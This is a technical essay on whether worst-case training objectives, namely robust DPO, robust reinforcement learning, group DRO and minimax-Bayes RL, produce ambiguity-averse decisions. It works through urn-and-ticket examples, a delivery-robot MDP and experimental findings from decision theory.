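*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets an adversary change the labellers' preferences for each pair of answers, as well as the prompts and the shares of different groups. Suppose 75 per cent of labellers prefer $A$ to $B$ and the true share could differ by up to 15 percentage points. For this pair alone, the possible shares run from 0.6 to 0.9, and the implied probability with the lowest worst-case loss is 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, tuning then multiplies the odds of $A$ against $B$ by 1.5, compared with 3 under ordinary DPO. If 45 per cent prefer $A$, the possible shares run from 0.3 to 0.6, the best implied probability is 0.5, and tuning does not change the odds. This is caution about departing from the reference model, but ordinary DPO would also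 leave the odds unchanged if exactly half of the labellers were known to prefer $A$.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead place one ambiguity set around the whole collection of preferences. They tuned a small model on labels that mostly rewarded expressions of fear, then evaluated it as the desired emotion shifted toward anger. Performance deteriorated with ordinary DPO but stayed stable with two worst-case versions. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a version using a KL set raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists lower average utility as one possible drawback of robust DPO, and notes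 that the preference labels may be systematically wrong.

None of these experiments gave a model a choice between known and unknown odds. They measured accuracy, perplexity or reward after a change in the data. The results are good reasons to use the methods, but they are not evidence about a model's attitude toward ambiguity.

### The predictor and the decision-maker

Someone still has to decide how to use a forecast of 0.5. A gambler who dislikes risk might pay only 35 for a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens. A program with a threshold of 0.4 would act on the forecast, while one with a threshold of 0.6 wouldn't. A planning program might compare the expected results of several actions, or it might take the worst case over an interval around the forecast, which would make it ambiguity-averse. But its designer had to supply that interval. Allowing 0.15 either side of 0.5 gives 0.35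 to 0.65, not the original 0.3 to 0.6.

The worst-case forecast can also leave out information that a cautious decision-maker needs. Suppose she has to say whether the event will happen, and her only concern is to avoid a wrong answer. With a forecast of 0.5, saying yes, saying no and flipping a coin all have a 50 per cent chance of error. With the set of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of error could be as high as 70 per cent for yes and 60 per cent for no, but it is 50 per cent for the coin whatever the probability. A maxmin decision-maker would therefore flip the coin, but she could not tell from the forecast alone that she should. Grünwald and Dawid make the same point about an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1, where the maximum-entropy distribution does not help find the answer with the best worst case.

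A predictor could report the whole interval instead. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) explains why this doesn't settle the decision. If a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens costs 40, and the forecast is "30 to 60 per cent", buying is better under some probabilities in the interval and worse under others. The decision-maker has to add a rule for combining them. If she averages the two ends, the ticket is worth 45 and she buys it. If she takes the minimum, it is worth 30 and she doesn't. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the attitude to ambiguity comes from her rule.

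Training a predictor to report an honest interval is also harder than training it to report a probability. Singh and colleagues cite several theorems showing that no fixed score of the usual kind makes reporting such an interval truthfully the uniquely best strategy. In their solution, the decision-maker tells the forecaster how likely she is to use each rule, such as averaging or taking the minimum, and a random draw among those rules determines the score. In their earlier work on the engineer with European hospital data, they proposed training a range of predictors in advance so that users could choose their own degree of caution.

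### When the language model makes the decision

A language model's text becomes a choice when it has consequences, for example when the model answers "accept" or "refuse" to an offer, or writes a command that places an order. The probability of the word "refuse" is then how often the model turns the offer down, not a forecast of what the urn contains. A model with a single distribution over text can refuse the red ticket, refuse the black ticket and accept the ticket on the 5–5 urn. Premise 3 is true of a model used this way, and the three-ticket test applies to it.

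The model could have learned this pattern from the people whose writing it imitates. Suppose 20 per cent of the writers in its training text always refuse a bet on the unknown urn, the rest always accept, and nothing in the text before the answer distinguishes them. After ordinary training, the model refuses 20 per cent of the time. If an engineer trains it for the worst mix of the two groups, the best model refuses half the time, because that gives both groups the same loss. Worst-case training therefore raises the refusal rate in this example, but if 80 per cent of the writers refused, it would lower the rate from 80 per cent to 50.

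In this example, the adversary chooses which writers the model must imitate, so training against the worst case amplifies whichever attitude is rarer in the text. The objective itself would favour known odds only if the adversary controlled what happens after the model accepts a bet, as it does in robust reinforcement learning.

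## Robust reinforcement learning: acting as if the worst-case model were true

In robust reinforcement learning, the policy chooses the actions and an imaginary adversary chooses the probabilities of what happens next. Premise 3, that the model makes choices, is therefore true here. Premise 4 is that the best policy under the objective makes each decision as a maxmin agent would. Whether this is true depends on how much freedom the engineer gives the adversary.

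### The robust Bellman recursion

A delivery robot can drive slowly or fast. A slow step earns 2 and never causes a breakdown. A fast step earns 3, but the robot then breaks down with a probability that could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. A broken robot loses 3 over the next step while a mechanic repairs it, and then it drives on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Let $v(s)$ be the best worst-case return from state $s$. These values satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

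$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\right],$$

where $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ contains the possible distributions over the next state $s'$ after action $a$. The term in square brackets is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For each action, the equation averages this term under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest average. The best action is the one whose lowest average is highest.

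Because the unknown values appear on both sides of the equations, the usual algorithm starts from a guess and recalculates the values until they settle. If it starts with zeros, a breakdown doesn't change the estimated future value in the first round, so driving fast looks better. The working robot's value becomes 3 and the broken robot's becomes −3. In the second round, driving slowly is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. For driving fast, the worst breakdown chance is 0.3, which gives 3 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3) = 4.08. Driving slowly is better from this round on, as the two values approach 20 and 15. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so 50 rounds bring both values to within about 0.1.

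The equation relies on the adversary being able to choose separately for each state and action, a condition called sa-rectangularity, so the adversary never has to allow a good outcome in one place to cause a bad one elsewhere. The calculation is much like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote down for an ambiguity-averse agent, except that the engineer's algorithm performs it before deployment and may leave behind only a table with the entry "drive slowly".

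### One model that explains the policy

The table shows the return from always driving at one speed, starting with a working robot.

| Policy | Breakdown chance 0.1 | Breakdown chance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Always fast | 25.0 | 17.2 |

Driving slowly has the better worst case. An ordinary maximizer would also drive slowly if it were certain that the breakdown chance was 0.3.

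Grand-Clément proves that this is true in general. Suppose the adversary can choose separately in each state, from a set that is convex and contains its limits. Then

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi,P) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \max_\pi R(\pi,P).$$

On the left, the adversary sees the policy before picking a model; on the right, it picks the model first and the policy can adapt. The equality, known as strong duality, means the adversary does equally well either way. It also implies that the robust-optimal policy is optimal in the ordinary sense for some fixed model $P^*$ in the set. If the adversary chooses separately for each action as well, the set need not be convex, and some optimal policy never randomizes. Grand-Clément explains that the most damaging choice for one action doesn't depend on how often the policy takes the others, so the adversary doesn't need to see the policy.

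We can therefore read a robust-optimal policy as an expected-utility maximizer with a pessimistic as-if belief, but more than one belief can fit the same policy. Driving slowly is best for every breakdown chance above 2/9 (about 0.22), so an engineer certain that the chance was 0.25 would get the same policy as one who allowed anything from 0.1 to 0.3. An observer who sees only the policy can't recover the ambiguity set, or even tell whether there was one.

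*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses duality to build a robust policy from ordinary ones. The algorithm solves the problem for one model, then looks for the model in which the resulting policy does worst. It solves the problem for that model too, assigns each action its lowest value across the models solved so far, and picks the action with the highest such value. It repeats these steps until the policy's worst-case return matches the predicted value.

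For the robot, the algorithm might begin with a breakdown chance of 0.1, where driving fast is best and returns 25.0. The worst model for that policy has a breakdown chance of 0.3, which lowers the return to 17.2. In this second model, a slow step is worth 20 and a fast step 19.65, assuming the robot drives as well as possible afterwards. These are also the lowest values across the two models, so the algorithm switches to driving slowly. No model reduces the return from driving slowly below 20, so the search ends. Zouitine and colleagues prove that the values always converge, but not always to the correct ones. They found that a neural-network version was competitive with leading robust methods on standard benchmarks.

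### When the best policy must randomize

The as-if reading is weaker when the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state are linked. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent tries one of two doors at each step. Exactly one door is unlocked, door A with probability $p$ and door B otherwise, and $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 if door A opens and 2 if door B opens. The game ends when a door opens, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5.

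An agent that always tries the same door earns nothing in the worst case, which is $p = 0$ for door A and $p = 1$ for door B. The best policy tries door A with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73, and secures a return of 0.845 for every $p$. Grand-Clément shows that such a policy never has to mix more than $k + 1$ actions in a state, where $k$ is the number of independent ways the model can vary there. Here only $p$ varies, so two actions are enough.

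The worst-case model for this policy also has $p \approx 0.73$. Both doors are then worth 0.845, so an ordinary maximizer who believed this model would have no reason to choose the robust policy's exact mix of doors. Trying door A every time would be equally good under this model, but that policy has a worst case of zero. Duality guarantees only that the robust policy is among the best responses to $P^*$, not that every best response to $P^*$ is robust.

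### The three-ticket test for a policy

Suppose an engineer trains a policy on only one offer from the three-ticket test, the red ticket on the urn with 3 to 7 red balls. The ticket's worst case is worth 3, so the policy takes the sure 4. The objective doesn't determine whether it would accept the black ticket, because a policy that would accept it and one that would refuse it have the same training score. The first would choose like someone who thinks the urn holds 3 red balls, and the second like a maxmin agent. A neural network's choice would depend on how it generalizes.

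Now suppose the state includes the colour of the ticket and the type of urn, and the adversary chooses separately in each state. The engineer lets the share of red vary from 0.3 to 0.7 for the unknown urn and fixes it at 0.5 for the other.

| Offer | Share of red in the worst-case model | Value of the ticket | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, unknown urn | 0.3 | 3 | Refuses |
| Black, unknown urn | 0.7 | 3 | Refuses |
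| Red, 5–5 urn | 0.5 | 5 | Accepts |

The policy passes the test, and premise 4 is true of it. But the duality theorem still applies, so a single model must explain all three choices. In that model, the number of red balls in the urn depends on the bet, with 3 when the policy is offered red and 7 when it is offered black. The number can vary this way because a transition model has a separate entry for every state.

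Whether the policy is ambiguity-averse therefore depends on which as-if beliefs an observer allows. The belief in the table is that of an ordinary maximizer who suspects the sellers of stocking the urn against her. Filling the urn before announcing the offers rules that belief out. The policy cannot know when the tester filled the urn, as a sceptic could point out, but the same worst-case objective would produce the same policy even if the state included this information, as long as the adversary could still choose separately for each ticket.

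As with other worst-case objectives, the result also depends on whether the engineer exempts the known odds from doubt. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a common design without this exemption, in which the adversary can shift all of a simulator's transition probabilities, up to the same limit on KL divergence. With a limit of 0.082, which lets even odds shift to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the policy would refuse the known-odds ticket too. Grand-Clément's general form allows a different limit for each state and action, but someone has to decide which odds count as known.

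### Pessimism that looks bold

A policy can avoid unknown odds and still take risks. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 10 with a probability that could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and a new action gives the same reward with a known probability of 0.3. In the worst case, the familiar action has an expected reward of 2 and the new one has an expected reward of 3, so the policy switches to the new action, even though it fails 70% of the time.

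If the familiar action really succeeds half the time, the switch lowers the average reward from 5 to 3. An observer who saw only the results would probably call the policy reckless. The policy would also choose the new action over a sure 2.9, because its objective doesn't penalize risk when the odds are known. An ordinary maximizer of average reward would make the same choices if it assigned the familiar action a 20 per cent chance of success.

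A tester who expects a cautious policy to choose familiar or low-variance actions could therefore miss its pessimism. The relevant comparison is between the actions' worst cases, and the action with the better one may be new, risky, or both.

### Behaviour that the objective leaves open

Suppose the adversary in the example with the doors could set each door's chance of opening separately, anywhere from 0 to 1. It could then keep both doors shut forever, so every policy would have a worst-case return of zero and all policies would score equally under the objective. If each door had at least a 5 per cent chance of opening, the best policy would be to always try door B, because its reward is larger.

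The same problem can occur in more realistic training. If one maze in a set has a sealed exit, and the only reward is for reaching the exit, every policy scores zero in that maze. A robot that finds the exit of every other maze then has the same worst-case score as a robot that stands still. The objective therefore favors no policy over any other, including the cautious explorer an engineer might expect it to produce.

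One remedy that makes training useful in the mazes is to score a policy by its regret, the difference between its return and the best possible return in the same model. Regret is zero for every policy in the sealed maze, so only the solvable mazes matter. Oren and colleagues' excess loss does the same for language models. But minimizing the worst regret also removes the preference for known odds. In the three-ticket test, accepting the red ticket has a regret of at most 1, when the urn holds 3 red balls and the sure 4 would have been better. Refusing it has a regret of up to 3, when the urn holds 7. A policy that minimizes its worst regret without randomizing therefore accepts the red ticket, and the black and known-odds tickets too.

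The worst-case objective also leaves a policy's behaviour unspecified in states the policy never visits. Suppose a broken robot could either call the mechanic or spin its wheels forever, losing 3 at each step. The robot that always drives slowly never breaks down, so its worst-case return is 20 whichever it would do after a breakdown. That is the best possible return for a robot that starts in working order. A robot trained this way could therefore spin its wheels forever if it started out broken.

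Grand-Clément compares this with game theory, where players in an equilibrium may have bad plans for parts of the game that they never reach. Requiring a policy to be optimal from every starting state rules out such plans. Robust value iteration meets this requirement when the adversary can choose separately in each state, because it computes a value for every state. A network that learns only from the states it visits has no such guarantee.

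The as-if belief is also undetermined in unvisited states. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, every model in the set gives the policy the same return, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of a state that the policy never reaches ranges from −4.5 to 4.5 across the models. An observer can therefore say that the policy acts as if a worst-case model were true, but not what that model predicts about the unvisited state.

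### How conservative robust policies are

Researchers often describe robust policies as conservative, meaning they give up return in the expected conditions to improve their worst case. If the robot's simulator has a breakdown chance of 0.1, driving slowly lowers the nominal return (the return in the simulator) from 25.0 to 20 but raises the worst-case return from 17.2 to 20. Zouitine and colleagues call robust policies "by design, very conservative", particularly when the ambiguity set is large and the adversary chooses separately for each state and action.

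Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Process* how an adversary's separate choices can make a robust policy more conservative. Suppose a road has two stretches. The first takes 1 hour in dry weather and 5 in rain, and the second takes 5 hours in dry weather and 1 in rain. The weather is the same on both, so the journey always takes 6 hours. An adversary that chooses the weather separately for each stretch can pick rain for the first and dry weather for the second, for a total of 10 hours. A robot that plans against this adversary would prefer a detour that always takes 8 hours.

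Goyal and Grand-Clement avoid such impossible combinations by building all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors, such as the weather. The adversary chooses the factors, and each choice affects every state that depends on that factor. They prove that some optimal policy is deterministic and is still optimal for a single model. In two numerical examples, their policy had better worst-case and nominal returns than a policy that allowed a separate worst case in each state. Some of the apparent caution of robust policies therefore comes from guarding against models that couldn't occur.

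Approximations made during training can make a policy still more pessimistic. Kim and Sreenath point out that an algorithm that samples possible next states and plans for the worst of them may plan for a distribution outside its own ambiguity set. Suppose nine of ten equally likely next states are worth 10 and the other is worth 0. The average is 9, but an algorithm that samples the bad state plans for 0. Putting all the probability on that state requires a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. If the engineer allows only 0.1, the adversary can raise the bad state's probability from 0.1 to about 0.26. The correct worst-case value is then 7.4, so a policy that plans for 0 is far more pessimistic than the engineer intended.

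Kim and Sreenath therefore calculate the worst case with a formula closely related to exponential utility. A small network predicts how strongly to weight bad outcomes in each state. Their algorithm also trains on simulators with different physical parameters, giving more weight to those where the policy does badly. These design choices partly determine how conservative the policy is. Kim and Sreenath report that their policies outperformed other robust methods under unfamiliar dynamics while preserving performance under the training conditions.

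Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when an attacker can slightly distort a policy's observations, the gap between its nominal and worst-case return is at most a constant times the average change in its action probabilities. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, that constant is 20,000, but the gap can never exceed 200 anyway. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack changes those probabilities by less than 0.01 on average.

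A small gap also doesn't show that a policy is good. In the robot example, the gap is 7.8 for driving fast and zero for driving slowly, but it is also zero for a parked robot that earns nothing. Andam and colleagues instead maximize the nominal return subject to a minimum worst-case return. During training, the weight on robustness rises whenever the policy misses that minimum and falls once the policy meets it. For a robot that has to pick one speed, a minimum of 17 leads to driving fast and a minimum of 19 to driving slowly, so the engineer's choice of minimum determines how conservative the policy is. In their setting, the policy is also trained to withstand misleading observations, so its caution isn't evidence of how it would act when the odds are unknown.

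*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 17 robust algorithms across 273 configurations of disturbances. The disturbances affected observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, delays and the meaning of visual cues. On average, the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both groups did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The gains from robust methods varied by task and type of disturbance, and were larger for methods that kept interacting with an environment than for those that learned from a fixed dataset.

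These averages don't isolate the effect of a worst-case objective, because the algorithms use different methods to make policies robust. Some plan against an adversary, while others smooth the policy's responses or train on randomly varied environments. Two methods that both count as robust can favour different choices. In the robot example, training on breakdown chances drawn evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 would favour driving fast, with an average return of 20.9, while a worst-case objective would favour the pessimistic choice of driving slowly.

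Chen and colleagues also found that the type of disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did best. The duality theorem describes the best policy for a stated ambiguity set, but their results suggest that the policies engineers train can have strengths and weaknesses that the set doesn't predict.

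## Whether the worst case is taken once or in every decision

The ticket-buying policy that passed the three-ticket test had trained against an adversary who could choose the urn's contents separately for each offer, with 3 red balls when the ticket was red and 7 red balls when it was black. A real urn has the same contents whichever ticket is offered. If the adversary has to fix the contents once, before the offer, the best policy under the same kind of objective may show no preference for known odds.

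### One urn for every offer

Suppose training offers the red ticket with probability $q$ and the black ticket with probability $1-q$, each against a sure 4. The share of red balls, $p$, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the policy accepts red tickets with probability $a$ and black ones with probability $b$, its average return is

$$R = q\left[10pa + 4(1-a)\right] + (1-q)\left[10(1-p)b + 4(1-b)\right],$$

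which simplifies to

$$R = 4 + qa(10p-4) + (1-q)b(6-10p).$$

When training offers both tickets equally often, a policy that accepts both earns $4 + \frac12(10p-4) + \frac12(6-10p) = 5$, whatever the urn holds. No policy can guarantee more, because every ticket is worth 5 if the urn holds 5 red balls. Refusing both tickets guarantees only 4. The best policy under the worst-case objective therefore accepts both. It would also accept a ticket on the 5–5 urn, because that ticket is worth 5 for every $p$. It therefore treats known and unknown odds alike.

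A maxmin agent that considers each offer separately refuses both unknown tickets. The two disagree because they combine the same numbers in a different order. Let $w_x$ be the frequency of offer $x$, and $V_x(\pi,p)$ the policy's expected payoff from that offer. The training objective and the agent's separate evaluations correspond to

$$\min_p \sum_x w_x V_x(\pi,p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_x w_x \min_p V_x(\pi,p).$$

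In the formula on the left, the minimum is outside the average, so the same urn applies to every offer. In the formula on the right, the minimum is inside the average, so the worst urn can differ from offer to offer. For the policy that accepts both tickets, the left-hand formula gives 5 and the right-hand one gives 3.

Now suppose 80 per cent of the offers are red. The return becomes

$$R = 4 - 3.2a + 1.2b + (8a-2b)p.$$

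The return doesn't depend on the urn's contents when $8a = 2b$, or $b = 4a$. It is then $4 + 1.6a$, and since $b$ can't exceed 1, $a$ can be at most 1/4. At that value, the policy accepts every black ticket and one red ticket in four, which guarantees 4.4. No policy can guarantee more, because the urn might hold 4 red balls. A red ticket is then worth 4, the same as refusing it, and a black one is worth 6, so the most any policy can earn is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4.

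Similar algebra gives the best policy for other frequencies.

| Share of red offers | Accepts red | Accepts black | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | always | always | 5.0 |
| 60% | 2 times in 3 | always | 4.8 |
| 80% | 1 time in 4 | always | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1 time in 9 | always | 4.2 |

The urn, the prices and the ambiguity set are the same in every row. As red tickets become more common, the policy turns down more of them because black tickets are then too rare to offset the losses on red ones. Someone who believed that the urn held 4 red balls could make all of these choices, so none of the rows is evidence of ambiguity aversion.

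The result is different for a policy that can't randomize. When 80 per cent of offers are red, accepting everything earns only 3.8 if the urn holds 3 red balls, and accepting only one colour can also earn less than 4. The best such policy refuses both tickets and accepts the one on the 5–5 urn, so it passes the three-ticket test. When 70 per cent of offers are red, accepting everything guarantees 4.2, and the policy fails the test. The best policy changes at 75 per cent, and an observer who didn't know the training frequencies could mistake this for a change of attitude.

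These figures are calculated for the best possible policies, not measured from trained ones. A network might learn a worse policy, or an engineer might deploy only the network's most probable action, which in the 80 per cent case would mean refusing red and accepting black.

### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used the same hedge in 1961 to criticize the preferences Ellsberg had described. Saito (2014) sets out the argument in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*. Tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black already gives an even chance of winning from the unknown urn, so a person has no reason to pay extra for known odds. In training, the ticket is chosen at random, so a policy that accepts every ticket is also betting on a colour picked by chance.

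Saito finds three problems with Raiffa's argument. First, Raiffa considers the coin separately for each colour of ball. A person could equally consider the ball separately for each result of the coin, and she would then face unknown odds after either result. Second, Ellsberg's subjects couldn't freely choose both a colour and an urn. Third, the person has to follow the result of the toss, but she may change her mind if she slightly prefers red and the toss selects black.

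These problems do not arise when an engineer trains a policy on a fixed urn with random offers. For each possible urn, the objective averages over the offers, as Raiffa did. Training chooses the responses to both tickets together, and the finished policy then gives the chosen response to whichever ticket is offered.

Saito lets a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 represent how far a person believes that randomizing removes the ambiguity. With 3 to 7 red balls, a fair coin toss between the two bets is worth

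$$5\delta + 3(1-\delta) = 3 + 2\delta$$

to her, so she prefers it to a sure 4 when $\delta$ is above one half. The training objective corresponds to $\delta = 1$, and a fresh worst case for each ticket corresponds to $\delta = 0$.

In other theories, the value of randomizing depends on whether it happens before or after the unknown state is settled. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, describe someone unfamiliar with the weather in both Athens and Beijing. A lottery that gives her a bet on one city or the other always leaves her with an ambiguous bet, so it gives her no protection. It also makes her think about two cities instead of one, so in their model she may value the lottery below either bet. But randomizing after the state is settled can help her, because it evens out her payoffs across states.

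In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020), nature settles part of the uncertainty before the person moves and the rest afterwards. Suppose nature first decides whether the urn will hold 3 to 5 red balls or 5 to 7, and picks the exact number after the coin toss. In the 3-to-5 case, a bet on red has a worst case of 3 and a bet on black has a worst case of 5. The coin toss is therefore worth 4, and by symmetry it is also worth 4 in the other case. Randomizing removes half the loss from ambiguity. A policy that accepts both tickets would have the same value if the engineer's adversary chose a range before the offer and an urn from that range after it.

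Experiments suggest that people use such hedges, though unevenly. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) used the urns from their earlier experiment, with a 49 per cent chance of winning on white and unknown odds on green and yellow. Some subjects could also let a coin decide whether they bet on green or yellow, with someone else tossing it after the draw. This bet wins half the time whatever the urn holds, so choosing white instead is a mistake even for an ambiguity-averse person. The table shows how many subjects chose white, first with only the standard instructions and then after two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's hedge and the other pointing out that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed.

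| Options | White, no videos | White, both videos |
|---|---|---|
| White, green, yellow | 26 of 58 (45%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same plus the coin bet | 20 of 54 (37%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |

After the videos, the coin bet made a large difference. Kuzmics and colleagues say they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. They interpret the results as showing that many subjects hadn't fully understood the problem, and that people who understand it better tend to choose as theories of ambiguity aversion predict.

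The experiment in *Randomize at your own risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) is closer to the training problem. Subjects could bet on a bag with one red and one blue chip or, for a slightly larger prize, on a bag with two chips of unknown colours. When they picked a colour and chose a bag once, about 50 per cent chose the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag for each colour, knowing that a die would determine which choice counted. Choosing the unknown bag for both colours then wins half the time whatever the bag contains, much like accepting every ticket when red and black offers are equally common. Only 25 to 29 per cent of these subjects made choices that revealed ambiguity aversion. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as one problem and the rest treated each choice separately.

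It made little difference whether the die roll came before the choices or after the draw. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag after the die roll. This should have made the hedge useless according to the theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, but subjects still showed much less ambiguity aversion than those who made a single choice.

The three-ticket test has the same weakness. If the tester fills one urn, announces all the offers and pays out on one of them at random, an ambiguity-averse agent that considers the offers together can accept both unknown tickets as a hedge, so accepting both is only weak evidence of ambiguity neutrality. Making each offer in a separate session, with no memory of the others, removes the hedge but gives the tester less control over what the agent believes about the urn. Refusing both unknown tickets and accepting the known one is evidence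 of ambiguity aversion under either procedure.

### Plans made before and after an observation

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) compares decision rules that have the best worst case before an observation with rules that have the best worst case after it. In one example, an agent must predict whether an event will happen. She knows that the event has probability two thirds, and she will see a signal before predicting, but she doesn't know how the signal relates to the event. Before she sees the signal, the plan with the best worst case is to ignore it and always predict the event, which is wrong one third of the time. After she sees it, the probability of the event given that signal could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best worst case comes from tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. She knows beforehand that she will abandon her plan whatever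 the signal is.

For the ticket policy, the signal is the colour of the ticket. Before the offer, with both colours equally likely, a policy that accepts every ticket has exactly a one-half chance of holding a winning one. After an offer of either colour, that chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. A plan made in advance accepts both colours and secures an average of 5, while an agent that works out the worst case after each offer refuses both and gets 4.

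Grünwald and Halpern explain the disagreement by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution. The agent's best strategy is to follow the plan made in advance if the bookie has to pick before the signal appears, and to work out the worst case again if he picks after seeing it. Neither procedure is irrational, but each protects against a different opponent. The agent can be worse off for having seen the signal, because the bookie saw it too. Most real decisions involve no bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, so someone has to decide which protection is appropriate.

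They also prove that the two approaches agree when the ambiguity set is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of a possible distribution for the signal with possible distributions for what follows each signal. The set for the fixed urn isn't rectangular, because a 0.3 chance of winning with red always comes with a 0.7 chance of winning with black. Making it rectangular means adding the case in which both tickets have a 0.3 chance of winning. Accepting everything then has a worst case of 3, so the plan made in advance is also to refuse both tickets.

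This settles premise 4 for the tickets. The best policy chooses as a maxmin agent would if the adversary can pick the worst urn separately for each offer, but it might choose differently if the adversary must use the same urn for every offer. The same distinction applies to starting states in reinforcement learning. Grand-Clément writes a policy's return as an average of its values over the possible starting states. If the adversary can choose separately in each state, one combination of choices minimizes all these values at once, so taking the minimum before or after averaging gives the same result. The order can matter if the adversary's choices are linked across states.

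When the minimum is taken once, over average outcomes, worst-case training tends to produce choices that a single belief can explain. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) argues that someone who follows Wald's minimax approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, yet always chooses as if she were maximizing it. Wald's approach selects a complete decision rule in advance, as training does. The policy that can't randomize and refuses both tickets doesn't contradict this, because Wald's theory allows randomized rules.

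### A policy that learns about the urn

Many policies have memory, so they can learn from what they observe. Suppose nature chooses a *prior*, a probability for each possible environment, without knowing which policy the agent will use. Chance then picks one environment, which stays fixed while the policy acts. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) studied policies that are best against the worst prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea further and proved that, with finitely many environments, states and actions and a fixed number of steps, the policy with the best worst case is also a best response to a least favourable prior. That policy therefore acts like a Bayesian learner who starts with that prior and updates it on new evidence.

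Suppose the urn holds either 3 or 7 red balls. The policy sees two balls drawn with replacement, and is then offered a red or a black ticket with equal probability. The least favourable prior gives each urn a probability of one half. After one red and one black draw, the urns are still equally likely, so each ticket is worth 5 and the policy accepts either one. After two red draws, the probability that the urn holds 7 red balls rises to about 0.84. The red ticket is then worth about 6.4 and the black one 3.6, so the policy accepts red and refuses black. After two black draws, it does the reverse. Its average return is 5.11 with either urn, slightly more than the 5 it could guarantee without the draws.

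A maxmin agent that keeps every urn the draws haven't ruled out would still refuse both tickets after two red draws, because the draws could have come from either urn and each ticket's worst case is still 3. Unlike this agent, the policy becomes less cautious as evidence comes in, and its caution always fits a single set of probabilities.

As in the example with the two doors, a best response to the least favourable prior is not always robust, and Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the robust policy may have to mix several best responses. In the case with 80 per cent red offers, the least favourable belief is that the urn holds 4 red balls. Under that belief, always accepting red and never accepting it are equally good, provided the policy accepts black. But each has a worst case of 3.8, and only a policy that accepts one red ticket in four guarantees 4.4.

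Their experiments scored policies by regret, which avoids the problem of the sealed maze. In a problem with two slot machines and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was close to uniform, with slightly more weight on extreme chances of winning. In another test, with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, they compared an approximately minimax policy with policies trained as best responses to a uniform prior and to the worst prior found. The minimax policy was the most robust across six priors. This is evidence of robustness, but the experiments didn't offer the policies a choice between known and unknown odds.

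### Where training methods put the minimum

*Domain randomization* means training a policy in many versions of a simulator, for example with different friction or lighting. The engineer can also let an adversary choose the settings. The table applies this and two other methods to the tickets, assuming that red and black offers are equally common. The last column follows from the methods' definitions, not from experiments.

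| Method | What the adversary chooses | Minimum | Unknown tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with one group for each possible urn | The mix of urns, before the offers | Outside the average | Accepts both |
| Domain randomization, adversary moves first | One urn for a whole batch of offers | Outside | Accepts both |
| Domain randomization, adversary sees each offer | A new urn for each offer | Inside | Refuses both |
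| State-by-state robust model | The odds for each ticket separately | Inside | Refuses both |

The name of a method therefore doesn't reliably predict the attitude it will produce. Group DRO gives another result if the engineer makes a separate group for each combination of urn and ticket. Accepting a red ticket then lowers the worst group's score to 3, because of the group with 3 red balls, so the best policy refuses both unknown tickets. Refusing them limits the worst group's score to 4, which the policy gets whether it accepts or refuses the known-odds ticket, so the objective doesn't determine the choice that would reveal a preference for known odds.

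Decisions made at different times can also hedge each other. Suppose a policy accepts a red ticket and later a black one on the same urn. If the urn's contents stay fixed, the two expected payoffs add up to 10, compared with 8 for refusing both. If the adversary can restock the urn between the offers, the worst case for accepting both is 6. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between transition probabilities that stay fixed and ones that nature draws again at every step.

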